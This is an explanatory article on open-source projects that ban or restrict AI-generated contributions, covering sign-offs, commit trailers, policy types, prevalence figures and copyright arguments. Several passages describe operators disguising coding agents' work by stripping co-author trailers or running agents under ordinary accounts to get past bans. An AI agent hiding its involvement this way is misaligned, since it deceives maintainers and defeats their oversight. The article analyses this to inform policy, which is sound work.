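# Bans on AI-Generated Contributions to Open-Source Software and Their Effect on Oversight of AI Agents

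## How code enters an open-source project and who answers for it

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy, change and pass on under a public licence. Much of it, including the Linux kernel that runs most servers and every Android phone, grows through changes that outsiders send in. Some projects now refuse any change produced by an AI system, however good it is. Such a rule is a provenance-based ban, where provenance means who or what wrote the code and with which tools. Supporters of the bans cite copyright, the quality of AI-written code and the hours that volunteers spend checking it. Critics answer that a project often cannot tell who wrote a change, and that a ban gives people who run AI agents a reason to hide them. Judging these arguments requires knowing how a change gets into a project and how much the project learns about its sender in the process.

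### From a bug to a merged fix

Suppose a program crashes whenever its settings file is empty, and a user who can program decides to fix it. The project keeps its code in a repository, a store of files with their full history. Most projects track this history with a tool called Git, and many host the repository on GitHub, the largest site of its kind. The contributor copies the repository to their own machine, changes three lines, and adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. They save the result as a commit, a set of edits with an author's name, a date and a message that explains the change. Git uses whatever author's name the contributor typed into a setting on their machine.

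Next the contributor uploads the commit and opens a pull request, which proposes a change to the project's code for review by a maintainer, a person with authority to accept or refuse changes. Automatic checks usually run first and show whether the program still builds and passes its tests. The maintainer then reads the edits, asks questions, perhaps asks for a different approach, and finally either closes the request or merges it, which means accepting the change into the project. Linux kernel developers do much the same by email. Contributors send patches, which are text files that list the edits, and maintainers reply on a mailing list.

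Once merged, the fix reaches everyone who updates the program. If it breaks something six months later, the maintainers have to repair it, whether or not the contributor still answers messages. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, describe the assumptions this arrangement has relied on: that a patch has a human author who understands it and can vouch for it, that reviewers' attention is scarce and often unpaid, and that contributors should put in effort in return for it.

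### What the sign-off certifies

Many projects also require a sign-off before they accept the fix. The contributor adds a line to the end of the commit message, such as "Signed-off-by: Jane Doe" followed by an email address, to state that they have the right to submit the code, usually under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). According to an old kernel guide that the code-review tool Gerrit reproduces, the kernel's developers introduced sign-offs to track who did what as patches passed through several layers of maintainers.

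There is exactly one text of the certificate, as the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* points out, and projects copy it word for word. In OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin*, one such copy, the contributor certifies one of the following:

- They created the contribution "in whole or in part" and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- It builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, carries a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets them submit the modified version.
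- Someone else who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they have not modified it.

A last clause has the contributor accept that the contribution is public and that the record of it, name included, will stay.

The certificate's terms all concern rights. A person can truthfully sign off code that is slow or wrong, or that they do not understand, and the certificate has no line for the tools they used. (People disagree about whether anyone can truthfully sign off code that an AI wrote.) A sign-off also proves little by itself, since Git adds the line automatically if the contributor types a short option. The Oniro Project's *DCO-signoff* page warns that the project automatically rejects commits without a sign-off, and Probot's *Developer Certificate of Origin*, an add-on for GitHub, runs similar checks on pull requests. Such checks can establish that the line is there, but not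 that it is true. The sign-off does attach a name to the claim, so the project has somebody to go back to if the claim turns out to be false.

The sign-off is one of several commit trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of a change's description that record who or what contributed. In a typical example, a small patch to the kernel's documentation from July 2026, the trailers begin with the sign-off of the patch's author, Christian Brauner. Three "Reviewed-by" lines from other developers follow, and the sign-off of Jonathan Corbet, the maintainer who accepted the patch, is near the bottom. Readers can see from the trailers who vouched for the change and in what order.

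That patch changed the kernel's rules on trailers. Contributors who had AI help should add an "Assisted-by" line, which previously had to name the agent and the model version. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model, arguing that product names gave companies free advertising and were of little use to readers. Both versions are forms of disclosure, meaning a statement by the contributor that they used AI, sometimes including which tool and how much.

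The Linux kernel's rules treat disclosure and responsibility separately. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a sign-off because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, sign it off and take full responsibility for it. This accountability rule allows any tool but requires a named human to understand the change and answer for it.

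### Three ways AI takes part

The fix for the empty settings file could have involved AI in quite different ways.

In the mildest case, an assistant suggests the rest of a line, or the next few lines, as the contributor types in an editor, and the contributor presses a key to accept. This help leaves no explicit trace in the repository, as *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) notes, and the resulting commit looks like one typed by hand.

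The contributor can also hand the job to a coding agent, an AI system that edits code, runs tests and can submit changes with little human direction. Robbes and colleagues define it as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The contributor describes the crash in a sentence. The model outputs a call to a tool, such as a search for the code that reads the program's settings. The software around the model runs the search and adds the result to the exchange. The model then calls tools to edit the code and run a test, receives an error, makes another edit, and continues until its output indicates that the task is complete. Some developers approve every step, while others review only the final result or don't review it at all. In every case, the contributor submits the result under their own account.

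An agent can also submit code by itself. It picks up the bug report, writes the fix, opens the pull request and revises it when a reviewer comments. It still has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. GitHub's Copilot agent and Cognition's Devin open pull requests through dedicated bot accounts, so a maintainer can see at once that software sent them.

Outside that last arrangement, the submitting account is a poor guide to who wrote a change. Ghaleb (2026) points out in *AgenTag* that when developers run agents on their own machines, the pull requests go out under the developers' names, so the account does not show whether a human or an agent wrote the change. A maintainer who receives the settings-file fix from an ordinary account may be looking at three lines typed by hand, three accepted suggestions, or an agent's work that nobody has read. In AIDev, a large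 research collection that labels pull requests as agents' or humans', Ghaleb found that at least 5% of those labelled human disclosed an agent's help in their own text. The true share can only be higher, since the count leaves out contributors who did not disclose such help.

A bot account shows that an agent submitted the change, but not how closely a person directed the work. Nothing technical stops an operator from giving an agent the login to an ordinary account, and the pull request then looks like anybody else's.

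Trailers fill part of the gap, since many agents add a "Co-authored-by" line with their own name to each commit. AIDev can identify the work of Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, only by this line, because the agent commits under the developer's account. But Robbes and colleagues point out that users can switch these lines off in a settings file, which hides the agent's part in the work. The lines can also be lost unintentionally. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an index of agents' public output, notes that Claude Code's marks are lost in squash merges, where a maintainer combines all the commits of a pull request into one. Project rules also differ. Hora and colleagues found some projects that require an "Assisted-by" trailer and others that forbid the "Co-authored-by" trailer some agents add by default. A missing trailer is therefore weak evidence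 that a human wrote the code.

### How common coding agents are

An agent wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) takes these figures from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the September count and percentage are minimums. The percentages are shares of pull requests, not of lines of code. The figures also imply that pull requests without a detected agent grew by more than half in those six months. Undetected agents may account for some of that growth, but GitHub's numbers don't measure how much.

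GitHub's figure needs care when applied to open source, because the company's totals generally include private repositories, as EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes. Amplifying looks only at public work and counts only marks of AI use that any outsider can see. It found such marks on 17.8% of a sample of 1,990 recent pull requests. Its figure for October, across 32 programming languages, was 30.1%. Private company code must account for some of the gap between these numbers and GitHub's. Unmarked work must account for some too, because edits made with AI in an editor often appear under the developer's own identity, as does the output of the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's agent.

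Use of coding agents also depends heavily on a project's age. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched for agents' traces in about 12,800 projects created after August 2025, each with some following and at least 5,000 lines of code. They estimated that 72–76% used agents, against 26–33% of older projects. The lower range is probably the better guide to the long-established projects whose bans have drawn attention. Of the new projects with signs of an agent among their files, such as instructions written for it, 27% had no commit that the researchers could attribute to one. Robbes and colleagues leave open whether the agents in those projects did nothing or whether their activity is hidden.

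Review does not always make up for information missing from the account and the trailers. Amplifying sampled 268 merged pull requests by agents, in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), and found that a human other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The sample is small, and it includes teams merging their own agents' work, which differs from a stranger's agent submitting code to a volunteer project.

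### Rules about provenance, quality and conduct

An open-source project can set rules about the provenance of contributions, their quality, or the contributor's conduct. Provenance rules concern where the code came from. One example is a ban on AI-generated code, which Hora and colleagues found in a minority of the AI policies they collected. Quality rules concern the code itself. Under the Linux kernel documentation, for example, a fix must add no new build warnings and must pass the project's style-checking script. Conduct rules concern how the contributor behaves, and may include a cap on the number of pull requests one person can submit.

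The difference between these rules is clear when two people submit the same three lines for the settings file, one who typed them and one who got them from an agent. A quality rule treats the submissions alike, and a maintainer can apply it by running the code. A conduct rule may treat them differently, but only because of something the contributors did publicly, such as filing forty other requests that week. A provenance rule allows the typed lines and excludes the agent's, but the maintainer can't inspect the contributors' machines to check which is which. The project therefore relies on contributors to disclose that they used an agent, and under a ban, those who do so have their code rejected.

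Because of this dependence, rules about code contributions also affect oversight of AI agents. Oversight is the ability of people outside an agent's operation to see what it did, find who runs it, and correct or stop it. Maintainers do some of this whenever they question a bot's pull request or ask its operator to switch it off. Disguise is presenting an agent's work as a human's, either by false statement or by deliberately removing signs of AI use. Silence alone is not disguise, because a contributor who accepts an AI suggestion in a code editor and never mentions it has stated nothing false and removed nothing. An operator who strips the trailers from an agent's commits to get them past a ban is disguising the agent's work. Do provenance-based bans lead operators to disguise their agents? If so, does the lost oversight matter more than what the bans protect?

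## What the bans forbid and how common they are

Open-source projects that restrict AI differ in what they forbid. Some forbid contributors to use it at any point in their work, some refuse only code it wrote, and some accept that code as long as a person submits it. What a contributor has reason to hide therefore depends on the project. For example, asking a chatbot to explain an error message breaks the rules only where all AI use is forbidden.

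### Four kinds of rule

A total ban covers every use of AI in preparing a contribution. The maintainers of yt-dlp, a popular video downloader, forbid "LLMs, agents, or any other AI tools for any kind of contribution", as quoted by Hora and colleagues. The programming language Zig has a "Strict No LLM / No AI Policy" for prose as well as code. The broadest wording is probably that of stb, a set of small C and C++ libraries. Its maintainers refuse AI-generated code and documentation, as well as code and bug reports that AI has "reviewed or analyzed", according to Open Source Says No, a website that lists projects with bans.

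A ban on AI-written code applies to what contributors submit, and usually still lets them use AI to find bugs or learn how the program works. Gentoo, a version of Linux, adopted an early ban in April 2024. The operating system NetBSD followed in May, though its core team can approve exceptions in writing. In June 2025, QEMU, which lets one kind of computer run software built for another, banned contributions "believed to include or derive from" AI-generated content. Servo, a browser engine, bars content from "large language models or other probabilistic tools". These rules often cover more than code. According to Open Source Says No, Servo's ban extends to documentation and bug reports, and the video game Endless Sky's ban extends to artwork and translations.

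Total bans and bans on AI-written code are both provenance-based, meaning they depend on how the code was produced. Both forbid even a flawless three-line fix for the empty settings file if an agent wrote it.

A ban on autonomous agents lets contributors use AI but requires a person to be in charge. The maintainers of rust-analyzer, which helps code editors analyze Rust code, allow AI "as tools for contributing" but do not let autonomous agents open pull requests or issues (bug reports and feature requests). Code written by a model is acceptable if a person has understood it and submits it. The contribution guide for llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, instructs any agent "operating without human oversight" to stop and to remove llama.cpp from its list of targets. This works only if the agent reads the guide and follows it. SciActive, a software company,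 requires human authorship, but its policy also covers agents that contribute anyway. It treats whoever started the agent as the contributor, so the project can hold that person responsible if it can find them.

The mildest rules allow AI but require disclosure. Deno, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, requires contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request description. Its maintainers promise "no penalty for using AI tools", but they reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed AI use. Other projects require more detail. RustPython requires an "Assisted-by" trailer with the agent's name and the model version. PicoClaw requires every contributor to choose one of three levels: AI wrote the code and a person checked it, AI wrote a draft that a person changed significantly, or a person led the work. Kornia, a computer vision library, uses a similar scale. Its maintainers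 accept that the line between assisted and generated code is fuzzy, and promise not to penalise people for where they draw it.

### Hard cases

When an agent writes a whole fix and submits it, everyone can see how each rule applies. Much real work falls somewhere in between.

Suppose the contributor typed the first line of the settings-file fix and accepted an AI suggestion for the other two. The stb rule forbids this, since it excludes AI "in any way, shape, or form". The Servo and QEMU bans also cover the suggestion, since they name Copilot, which began as an autocomplete tool. Drupal, a system for building websites, requires contributors to disclose "significant" AI use, which it defines to include an entire function but not single-line autocomplete. The two accepted lines fall between those examples.

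As worded, Zig's ban on generated prose covers a description of a fix that a contributor wrote in Portuguese and had a language model translate into English. The maintainers of Directus, a data-management tool, expressly allow the use of AI to translate messages. SciActive publishes its policy in eight versions so that each project can choose whether to make exceptions for translations, patches from upstream projects, and material that never reaches the finished product.

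It is harder to tell whether the bans cover a fix that a contributor rewrites, by studying an agent's code and then writing their own version without looking at it. QEMU's phrase "or derive from" probably covers that version. Servo's rule concerns what a contribution includes, and the rewritten version may include none of the generated text. Neither wording contains a test for how much rewriting is enough to make the fix acceptable.

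AI may also find a bug without writing any of the fix, and projects treat this case differently. Suppose an AI tool reports that a program crashes on an empty settings file, and a person confirms the crash and fixes it without AI. OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, would accept the fix, because its interim policy allows private use of AI for research and debugging but bans generated content from the project, according to the Slopfree Software Index, another list of projects that refuse AI. The stb maintainers would refuse a bug report based on the tool's analysis, and yt-dlp's ban on AI "for any kind of contribution" appears to rule out the fix as well.

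Total bans are therefore clearer than bans on AI-written code, because they also forbid uses of AI that happen entirely on the contributor's own machine and may leave no mark on the code.

### Godot's fifteen lines

The maintainers of Godot, a free game engine, announced a stricter policy on 30 June (Godot, 2026). Anyone who uses an autonomous agent or practises "vibe coding" (letting AI write code one doesn't read or understand) is automatically banned from the project's GitHub repository. Contributors may not use AI for "substantial pieces of code" or to write to other people, though they may machine-translate what they wrote themselves. They may use AI for menial jobs such as code completion, but they must disclose any use of it in writing code.

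Under Godot's guidelines, whether a change is "substantial" depends on the amount of code, its complexity, the contributor's experience with the project, the part of the engine involved and the risk of merging the change. In a passage that Hora and colleagues quote, the maintainers regard a change of up to 15 lines as "generally trivial" and too small for copyright to protect, so they presume that anything shorter than 15 lines is trivial "unless otherwise shown". (The two statements differ on a change of exactly 15 lines.) Maintainers could still treat three lines in a delicate part of the engine as substantial, and they can apply the other criteria to longer changes.

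Under these guidelines, a person could have AI write the three-line settings-file fix, disclose it and submit it, but an agent that opened the same pull request would be banned. The June announcement is harder to reconcile with this, because it also requires "all code to be human authored". Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026) reports that the current rules let contributors accept an autocomplete suggestion if it matches what they would have typed by hand. Only the contributor can know whether it does, and even they may be unsure after reading the suggestion.

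Godot tightened its rules in June. An earlier version of its *Pull request rules and guidelines* discouraged AI but prohibited only contributions "made entirely by AI", and it exempted single-line completion from disclosure. GameMaker, a commercial game engine that publishes some of its source code under its own terms, adopted Godot's new guidelines, including the 15-line threshold, on 1 December 2026.

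### How common the bans are

Most projects with a written AI policy allow AI-written code. In a September 2026 study, Hora and colleagues started with the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, leaving out those with fewer than 100 commits or none in 2026. They searched for rules on AI in dedicated policy files, contribution guides and instruction files for coding agents, then read the matches by hand and found policies from 245 repositories. They added 36 from well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, the Apache Software Foundation and Zig, for a total of 281.

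Each of the three researchers classified a third of the policies. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements.

| Use of AI | Policies that forbid it | Policies that permit or encourage it | Policies with no rule on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code contributions | 42 (14.9%) | 234 (83.3%) | 5 (1.8%) |
| Comments and discussion | 78 (27.8%) | 41 (14.6%) | 162 (57.7%) |
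| Issues, bugs and security reports | 41 (14.6%) | 47 (16.7%) | 193 (68.7%) |

Only 15 policies, or 5.3%, forbid AI for every kind of contribution, as yt-dlp's does. Almost twice as many projects forbid AI in conversation as in code, so at least 31 must accept AI-written code while refusing AI-written comments. In those projects, a maintainer who asks why a fix works is entitled to an answer from a person. The maintainers of DuckDB, a database, want human-written comments and may hide any comment they believe AI wrote.

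Policies that allow AI contributions usually set conditions. About two-thirds of the policies require close human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and being able to explain the code. Disclosure of AI use is mandatory in 137 policies (48.8%), expressly optional in 13 and not mentioned in the other 131. Policies that specify where to disclose it usually name the pull request description (68 cases) and less often the commit message (28). Only the commit message is included with every copy of the code, because the description stays on GitHub.

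The researchers also counted 26 bans on autonomous agents, the third most common measure against low-quality AI submissions, after closing pull requests and blocking users.

These percentages describe only projects with a policy, and the search found no policy in most projects. The 245 repositories are about 12% of the 2,000, and the 42 bans on AI code would be about 2% even if all of them came from those 2,000. The search may have missed some rules because it covered files inside repositories, and some projects publish theirs elsewhere, as Servo does in an online handbook. Maintainers of projects without a policy can still reject AI contributions, as they can any other change.

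It is unclear whether bans are becoming more or less common. The earlier *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found 118 policies in 1,000 repositories, of which 78% allowed AI and 22% discouraged it. The later study takes the rise from 78% to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not moving towards restriction, but the comparison is weak evidence. The earlier "discouraged" group included the social network Mastodon, whose maintainers wrote only that they "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted work, while the later study counted outright prohibitions. The later sample also included less popular repositories and the 36 hand-picked policies.

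### Why the totals differ

On 11 November 2026, the website Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans, about half the number in the September study. The two counts cover different groups of projects. Three-quarters of the GitHub repositories with policies in the study had more than 19,300 stars, but only five of the 22 projects on the website have more than 20,000. The website also relies partly on visitors to suggest repositories, whose policies are then checked automatically. Its list omits yt-dlp, which has one of the strictest bans.

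Definitions of a ban differ too. The website includes Immich, a photo manager whose maintainers "ask" people not to open pull requests generated by a language model, and pdfcpu, a PDF tool that refuses work "created substantially by AI tools". A stricter count might leave out both. The website also includes a curated list of add-ons for Anthropic's Claude. The list's maintainers introduced their rule because of an "influx of PRs" and presumably don't object to AI in general.

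Counts also depend on their date, because projects change their rules. In August, the material collected by Hora and colleagues listed the search engine Meilisearch as a project that required disclosure. By November, Open Source Says No quoted a Meilisearch rule that refused all AI-generated content in "external contributions", a phrase that seems to leave the project's own staff free to use it. More changes may follow. In autumn 2026, nyalldawson's *Add QEP428* proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS.

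RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026) counts organisations instead of repositories, so one entry can stand for a single program or for a foundation with hundreds of them. The analysis firm began with 32 organisations and reached 70 within days as readers suggested more. A later version covers 87, of which 72 had formal policies. A list built this way favours projects whose rules people already talk about, so it is a useful guide to where bans appear but a poor basis for percentages. RedMonk found that bans first clustered in low-level software such as Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU, then spread to game engines and desktop programs like the image editor GIMP. Only a handful of the policies it surveyed dealt with autonomous agents.

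### Rules that forbid disclosure

Some projects restrict what contributors may reveal about their use of AI. Requests, a widely used Python library for fetching web pages, accepts code written with the help of language models but bans unsupervised agents. Hora and colleagues quote its rule that contributors who used a model "must remove any LLM co-author tags and take full ownership of every line". This makes the person who submits the code solely responsible for it.

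Removing such a tag to get past a ban would deceive the maintainers. Here the maintainers asked for its removal, so they are not deceived, but anyone who later studies the project's history will find only human names. A project can reject the co-author tag and still record the agent's involvement. RustPython also forbids "Co-authored-by" for agents, but it requires "Assisted-by" instead, which records the agent as a tool without crediting it as an author.

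AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template published in September that any project can copy into its repository, goes further. It bars bots and agents, and requires people to write their own issues, descriptions and comments. Private use of tools on a contributor's machine "is not policed, will not be asked about". Contributors may not add notes about AI, on the grounds that disclosure "does not make an unacceptable contribution acceptable", and a project may automatically close a submission that contains one. Under the enforcement rules, "Suspicion is enough" for maintainers to close anything they believe AI generated, and they don't have to give proof or an explanation.

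Hora and Robbes report that ClickHouse, a database whose maintainers regard AI as a normal tool for developers, lets contributors choose whether to describe how they used it. Under the *Human Responsible* template, by contrast, a contributor who mentions an agent may lose a chance of review that they would have kept by saying nothing.

The template is also unclear about code that an agent wrote and a person then checked. Its summary forbids only "unreviewed" AI output, and the policy itself excludes code that the contributor can't explain line by line. But anyone who submits a contribution also affirms "You wrote it yourself". If an agent wrote the three lines for the settings file, a contributor who understands them perfectly can't truthfully affirm that, and the ban on notes about AI prevents them from explaining.

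## The copyright and ethical arguments for a ban

QEMU's developers banned AI-generated code in June 2025 on legal grounds, saying they did not see how anyone could truthfully sign it off. Gentoo and NetBSD had banned such code a year earlier, partly because they doubted they could legally use it. QEMU dropped its full ban in December 2026 and began to accept small AI-written changes, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. But in *docs/devel*, a May draft of the relaxation, Bonzini (2026) had called the original concern "unchanged" and argued only that the balance of risk had shifted.

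### The certification argument

QEMU's *Code provenance*, the document that contained the ban, gives the fullest version of the argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. A contributor must certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.
2. Language models learn from huge amounts of code under many different licences, and their output may reproduce some of it.
3. The law has not settled the copyright and licence status of that output.
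4. So the contributor cannot honestly certify it, and the project will not carry the legal risk of accepting it anyway.

Michał Górny, the developer who proposed Gentoo's ban, argued that all large language models train on copyrighted material and would probably produce code that Gentoo could not legally use, according to heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*. The Gentoo Council, the project's seven-member governing body, approved the ban unanimously. Its motion, which Górny (2024) announced, lets the council reconsider if someone makes a case for a tool free of copyright, ethical and quality concerns. A clearer legal position alone would therefore not be enough to reopen the question.

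In its commit guidelines, NetBSD presumes that code from a language model is "tainted", the project's word for code whose licence may not allow its inclusion. The presumption applies even if no one has found that the model copied anything, and a developer who wants an exception has to show that the code is clean.

### What a contributor has to know

QEMU's first premise is true of any project that uses the Developer Certificate of Origin, but the certificate can be read more or less strictly. *Code provenance* interpreted it as requiring contributors to "fully understand" the copyright and licence status of the code. The certificate's wording on earlier work is milder, requiring only a statement to the best of the contributor's knowledge. Programmers routinely sign off with imperfect knowledge. Someone who spent ten years at a software company can't rule out that a function they write today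 resembles one they read there, and no project requires them to.

The individual clauses of the certificate are harder to get around. A contributor who takes a function from another project can look up its licence, but one who accepts a function from a model doesn't know whether an earlier version exists, so they have nothing to look up. They also can't use the clause for passing on a change that somebody else has certified, because nobody certified the model's output. QEMU named this clause and the one covering code based on earlier work as those that contributors might be unable to meet.

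The remaining clause covers code that the contributor created "in whole or in part". A programmer can plausibly sign under it if they worked out why the settings file crashed the program, had a model draft the fix and then reworked the draft. Someone who pasted in the error message and submitted the model's output has a much weaker claim.

In September 2025, while the ban was still in force, Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU developer at the software company Red Hat, tried to use this distinction. In *docs/code-provenance*, he proposed an exception for mechanical changes, where the creative part lies in deciding what to change and the rest is routine. A typical example is renaming a variable across two hundred files, which involves very little that a model could have copied from anyone.

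In another *docs/code-provenance* patch, Bonzini wrote that the project would decide on an exception by considering why a reasonable contributor might believe they could certify the result of a particular use of AI, and whether it was comfortable with that reasoning. An exception would not "solve the AI copyright problem". The standard for an exception is lower than full understanding, and probably more realistic, since few human contributors could meet the higher standard either.

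### Whether models copy code

The second premise has held up best. Even Red Hat, which judges the risk acceptable, concedes in a passage Bonzini quotes that "the possibility of occasional replication cannot be ignored".

Code copied by a model can put a project in breach of a licence even if the model was trained only on open-source code. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes the code to release their own changes under the same terms, which a project under a different licence may be unable to do. Even the most permissive licences usually require the author's copyright notice to stay with the code. If a model reproduces a function without its notice, the contributor can't tell from the output that there was one. The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts the cloud software OpenStack, encourages contributors to use open-source models trained on compatibly licensed content. This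 reduces the risk of conflicting licence terms but not the risk of missing copyright notices.

Careful review is a poor defence against copied code, because a reviewer would have to recognise sixty lines from a project they may never have seen. For this reason, Bonzini's draft rejects "attentiveness and oversight" as a practical answer.

The risk varies with the kind of code. Models are more likely to reproduce something that appears many times in their training data, such as a well-known sorting routine, than code that makes sense in only one program. Michael Tsirkin, another QEMU developer, replied to Bonzini's draft that a maintainer may be able to judge that a change is so specific to QEMU that accidental copying is almost impossible. By that reasoning, the three-line fix for the empty settings file carries hardly any risk, because it has to fit the names and structure of the code around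 it.

Courts have given little guidance on copied code. In *Doe v. GitHub*, a lawsuit filed in 2022, programmers complained that Copilot reproduced their code without their names and licence notices. The trial judge dismissed that claim in 2024 because the programmers had not shown identical copies, then allowed them to ask an appeals court whether the law requires identical copies. Rulings on training don't settle the matter, because a lawfully trained model can still produce a passage that belongs to someone else. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but the plaintiffs had not alleged that the model gave users copies of their work.

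Bonzini's draft notes that projects which accept AI-assisted code "have not run into serious legal trouble so far". This is some evidence that the legal risk is low, given how much of this code they have accepted. But a copied function can sit in a program for years before its original author notices, and most agent-written code is less than two years old. Authors who do notice may also accept a quiet removal, which leaves no court record.

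### When nobody owns the code

The third premise combines the risk that somebody else owns part of the code and objects to its use with the risk that nobody, including the project, owns it.

US law has become fairly clear on ownership. The US Copyright Office's guidance, as quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), lets people who use AI claim copyright in "their own contributions" to a work. An applicant who puts AI-generated text into a longer work should claim only the human-written parts and any creative selection and arrangement. In a January 2025 report, the Office added that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors.

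In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that US copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture with an AI system as its only author. The court didn't decide how much a person must add to a model's work to count as an author, which is what most programmers who use agents would want to know. Bonzini wrote in May 2026 that the status of model output "seems to be converging towards non-copyrightability".

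If this is right, it removes part of QEMU's difficulty, because nobody can complain that a contributor had no right to submit code that nobody owns. Bonzini similarly argues that the certificate concerns the right to contribute and does not require the contribution to be the submitter's own creative expression. QEMU's rules already allowed for code that copyright doesn't protect. Under *Code provenance*, a second author whose contribution was too trivial for copyright did not need to sign off. The certificate becomes a problem only when the AI's output contains a passage that belongs to someone else.

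Unowned code does cause trouble if the project later wants to enforce its licence. Linux and QEMU use the GNU General Public License (GPL), a "copyleft" licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source code on the same terms. That condition is binding only because breaking it infringes copyright, so a company could take an unprotected function out of QEMU, build it into a closed product and ignore the licence. This matters much less for NetBSD, because its licence lets companies keep their modified versions closed.

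LPAR, a blog critical of the Linux kernel's acceptance of AI, takes this further. It argues that if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel AI wrote, nobody can claim copyright in any of it, and the GPL becomes unenforceable in the US. That goes too far, because nothing in the guidance LPAR quotes takes away human authors' rights when AI-written code sits beside theirs, and people wrote most of the kernel before coding agents existed. The worry makes more sense for a newer file that mixes human and AI-written code. Anyone who sued over such a file would have to show which parts a person wrote, which would be much easier with a record of where AI was used.

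A ban protects a copyleft project against this loss of enforceable code if contributors obey it. However, the loss is gradual, and the small fixes that QEMU now accepts would add very little to it.

### Why some organisations accept the sign-off

Organisations that accept AI-written code mostly don't dispute that models can copy existing code. They ask contributors to take reasonable care and answer for the result, as with any other contribution. The OpenInfra Foundation welcomes AI tools of any kind, but every contribution needs a human author who signs the certificate, fully understands the work and takes responsibility for it. Its policy also states that copyright law still applies to existing works, so contributors are responsible for submitting somebody else's function even if an AI tool produced it.

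The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of projects, published its guidance on generative tools in 2023. Its regular contributors sign Apache's own agreement instead of the certificate, making similar promises about their right to submit. They may include a model's output if the tool's terms of use don't conflict with open-source licensing, and if the output contains no third-party material or only material they have permission to use. To check for third-party material, they can use tools that flag matches with existing code. The guidance also recommends a "Generated-by" line in the commit message.

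These conditions assume that a person handles the model's output before it reaches the project. In its more recent advice on agents, the Apache Software Foundation offers instructions that projects can copy into the files agents read. Under these instructions, an agent should write to a draft or a separate branch and leave any posting or merging to a human. The foundation explains, "Telling the human to review does not stop the agent posting."

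How much risk is reasonable also depends on who would have to defend a lawsuit. Red Hat has lawyers and money, but Bonzini points out that a community of individual developers has neither, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract QEMU for a long time. Red Hat and a volunteer project can therefore read the law the same way and still adopt different rules.

QEMU's developers settled on a compromise based on how easily they could undo a mistake. Bonzini's draft allowed AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, which the project could remove if a problem surfaced. It barred AI from core code that other parts depend on unless a maintainer agreed beforehand. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to that exception. He argued that a maintainer can choose to accept extra reviewing work, but if the aim is to limit the damage from tainted code,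 the whole project should follow the same rule. Tsirkin's point about code too specific to have been copied was a reply to Maydell.

OpenNET reports that the rules QEMU adopted in December cover only small changes, and that the community put off a decision on large ones because it could not agree. Contributors must mark AI-written code with an "AI-used-for" trailer and take responsibility for it. They may not send maintainers AI-written messages or descriptions, though they may use AI to correct their own grammar. QEMU now relies on records and small patches to manage the risk that led to its ban. QEMU's *docs*, the message that proposed the ban in 2025, had suggested revisiting the policy in "a few years", but the project did so after eighteen months.

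### A copied function found two years later

Suppose the maintainers of the program with the settings file merge a 60-line function that reads dates. An agent wrote it, and it closely matches a function from another project with an incompatible licence. Two years later, the original function's author notices the match and writes to the maintainers.

Some of the work of replacing the function is the same under any AI policy. Git shows which commit added each line and who signed it off. The maintainers can delete the function, ask someone who hasn't read it to write a replacement, and release a new version, but they cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. If fifty other functions rely on this one, the replacement must behave exactly the same way, which is why QEMU's draft kept AI out of core code.

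The AI policy matters when the maintainers try to find out whether the program contains other copied functions.

| What happened | What the project's history shows | Where the maintainers can look next |
|---|---|---|
| The project allowed AI and the contributor recorded it | A trailer on this commit and on other AI-assisted ones | All commits with the trailer |
| The project banned AI and contributors obeyed | No AI-written code, because none came in | If a person copied the function, that person's other work |
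| The project banned AI and the contributor hid it | The same as if everyone had obeyed | The contributor's other work, or everything merged in those years |

With a trailer, the maintainers can list every marked commit in seconds and compare that code with public code. The list would miss some autocompleted code, because Bonzini's draft told contributors not to add the trailer for autocomplete. QEMU also does not require contributors to name the model, so the maintainers could not identify the output of a tool that turned out to copy a lot of code.

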